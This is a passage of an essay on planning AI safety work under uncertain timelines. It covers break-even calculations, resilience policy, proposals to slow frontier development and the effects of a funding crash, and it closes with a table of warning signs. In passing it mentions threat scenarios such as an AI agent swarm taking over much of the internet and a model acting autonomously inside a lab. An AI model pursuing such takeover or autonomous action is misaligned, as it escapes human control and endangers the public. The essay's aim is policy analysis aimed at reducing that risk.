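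The calculation is sound, but it depends heavily on the one in five chance of transformative AI within five years. Ord wrote before forecasters such as Lifland and colleagues brought their dates forward, partly because of METR's report on Anthropic. If the chance were 60%, the book would keep only 40% of its value, and it would have to be 2.5 times as good as work with an immediate effect to match it. Ord also accepts that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which is another reason to prefer quick work.

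Some useful ideas take a long time to find. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord describes how the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their bomber fleets. Someone eventually proposed sawing the aircraft in half with a circular saw, where the other side's spy planes could see the pieces. An agreement to slow AI would need equally convincing ways to check for cheating, and a plan limited to the next year leaves little time to invent them.

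### Building resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that society has only a short time to prepare. They expect AI to change the world as much as industrialisation did, but gradually, because firms and institutions adapt slowly. They want policy to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They also argue that drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse, so they would set b in the break-even calculation much higher than Hobbhahn would.

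Kapoor and Narayanan developed the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepted that AI's economic effects looked normal so far but thought its dangers did not, because AI gains abilities that even its developers did not foresee. He thought this could justify banning some products. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that openly available models trail the best ones by only a few months, so restrictions gain little time unless governments keep tightening them. They preferred paying people to find security flaws, helping hospitals and power grids defend themselves, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

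They admit that slow adoption need not delay misuse, since an attacker needs no new workflow or training programme. They also admit that American governments have been bad at building resilience, which requires many agencies to cooperate. The approach therefore still depends on timing, because hospitals that become secure in 2032 are little help against an attack in 2028. Many of these measures also protect more against misuse than against a model acting on its own inside a laboratory.

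The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* supports some of the same policies for the opposite reason, arguing that because AI is so unusual, slowing the development of defences would be especially dangerous. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026), of the research organisation RAND, also treats resilience as essential, but for countries that want to compete in AI over many years. Measures supported by people with such different views of AI are probably a safe part of any plan.

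Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, calls his view a correct way to think about AI "unless and until" some break with the past occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. METR's findings don't show that such a break has occurred, but they make it riskier to plan only for gradual change.

### Proposals to slow down

People can also try to lengthen the planning horizon by slowing AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories asked the American government to help build the tools for doing so, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each laboratory, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement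 with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step.

Amodei assumes that progress will remain very fast unless somebody slows it. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet. He argued that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

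In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block risky training. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, making a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

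Such waits could add up to a year if they applied often enough. Suppose each generation takes six months to build and four generations separate today's models from a dangerous one. Without waits, the dangerous model would arrive after two years. A 90-day wait at each step would delay it by about a year, and a 60-day wait by about eight months. The delay would be shorter if companies could do other useful work on the next model while they waited.

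*People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, instead of limits on speed. Laboratories would agree on the limits and need safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, as a common measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

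This proposal assumes that superintelligence is within reach and that one number can track progress towards it. The second assumption is doubtful, because a limit on perplexity could have missed much of the improvement from reinforcement learning since late 2024. Anthropic's Kaplan made a similar objection in December, adding that the measure is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

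If technical performance stalled by itself, companies would seldom reach either kind of limit, so the limits would cost them little beyond inspections and paperwork. A well-designed limit is therefore a good hedge, because it takes effect mainly if performance keeps improving, which is when people need it. A law that specified today's model sizes or methods would become outdated sooner.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed regulation but objected to letting the industry police itself, and noted that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company's safety standards are far too low, and that its effort to lead on safety by staying at the front also speeds up its rivals. Both objections are reasons to have someone other than the laboratories set and check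 the limits, but neither shows that slowing down is a bad idea. A safety plan shouldn't count on the extra time from a slowdown until a rule is in force.

### What a funding crash could do

A crash could leave AI safety work with more time but less money. Forethought expects safety funders to be fairly rich if advanced AI comes early, because they have invested in leading AI companies, but warns that an AI winter could make those investments collapse. If a fund held 60% of its money in AI companies and they fell by 58%, the median fall that Warren and Gildea report for construction booms, the fund would lose about 35% of its value just as slow, expensive work became more worthwhile. If AI shares soar instead, it may be because progress is so fast that the fund has no time to spend its gains.

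The field has already lost a major funder suddenly. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* named the FTX Foundation and Open Philanthropy as crucial to reducing AI risk. By then, the money available to effective altruists had been growing by roughly 37% a year for years. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022, and the staff of its Future Fund resigned, warning that many promised grants would probably go unpaid. The collapse had nothing to do with AI, but it shows how much damage one failure can do when a few donors supply most of the money.

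Evidence about safety staff inside companies is thinner. In early 2023, after a bad year for technology shares, Microsoft closed its ethics and society team during a round of 10,000 job cuts, although it kept a central office for responsible AI. Safety teams can be cut during a boom too. OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team in May 2024, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the promise. We can learn little about this from the AI winters, because funding fell for AI research in general and hardly anyone worked on AI safety.

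A crash could lead to looser or tighter regulation. Roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on the AI story, and a record third of American wealth is in those shares, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A government facing losses that large might relax safety rules to help the industry recover. But a crash would also weaken AI companies' lobbying and might make voters angrier with them. Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934, after the crash of 1929, though its purpose was to protect investors rather than public safety.

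Accidents may matter more than share prices. In June 1889, more than 40 years after the railway mania, a runaway train near Armagh, in Ireland, killed about 80 people. Within three months Parliament had passed a law that let the government require better brakes and signalling on passenger railways, measures that inspectors had recommended for years. People who work on AI law can likewise have proposals ready for when politicians want them.

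### Signs for changing the horizon

A plan needs rules for when to revise it, or people will reopen the debate every time a new model comes out. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned readers against moving towards their view of AI as a normal technology merely because GPT-5 had disappointed them. A fall in AI share prices is a better reason to check a safety budget than to lengthen the planning horizon.

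Even a well-chosen warning sign can appear when no stall is coming. Suppose the chance of a stall in the coming year is 10%, and the sign appears in 80% of years with a stall and 10% of years without one. When the sign appears, the chance of a stall rises to 47%, still below the 75% threshold from the first example, so preparing for fast progress remains the better plan. A second, independent sign of the same quality would raise the chance to 88%, enough to change plans. Planners need less confirmation for signs of acceleration, because failing to prepare for fast progress is the worse mistake in that example.

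The thresholds below are judgements. The first two signs both rely on METR's work, so a planner should not treat them as independent. The spending figure measures investment, so if it falls, a planner should review budgets first.

| Sign | State in late 2026 | Lengthen the horizon if | Shorten the horizon if | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon for the best model | Growing about tenfold a year | It grows less than threefold in a year | It grows more than thirtyfold in a year | December 1, 2027 |
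| METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic | About twice the 2024–25 pace | It falls to 1.2 times or less | It reaches three times or more | June 30, 2027 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | Growing about 2.5-fold a year | Growth falls below 1.5-fold a year | Growth rises above fourfold a year | September 30, 2027 |
| Combined capital spending of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta | No fall yet | It is lower than a year earlier for two quarters in a row | No change | November 15, 2027 |
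| Required waits between generations of models | Proposed only | A rule is in force and outsiders check compliance | No change | December 31, 2027 |
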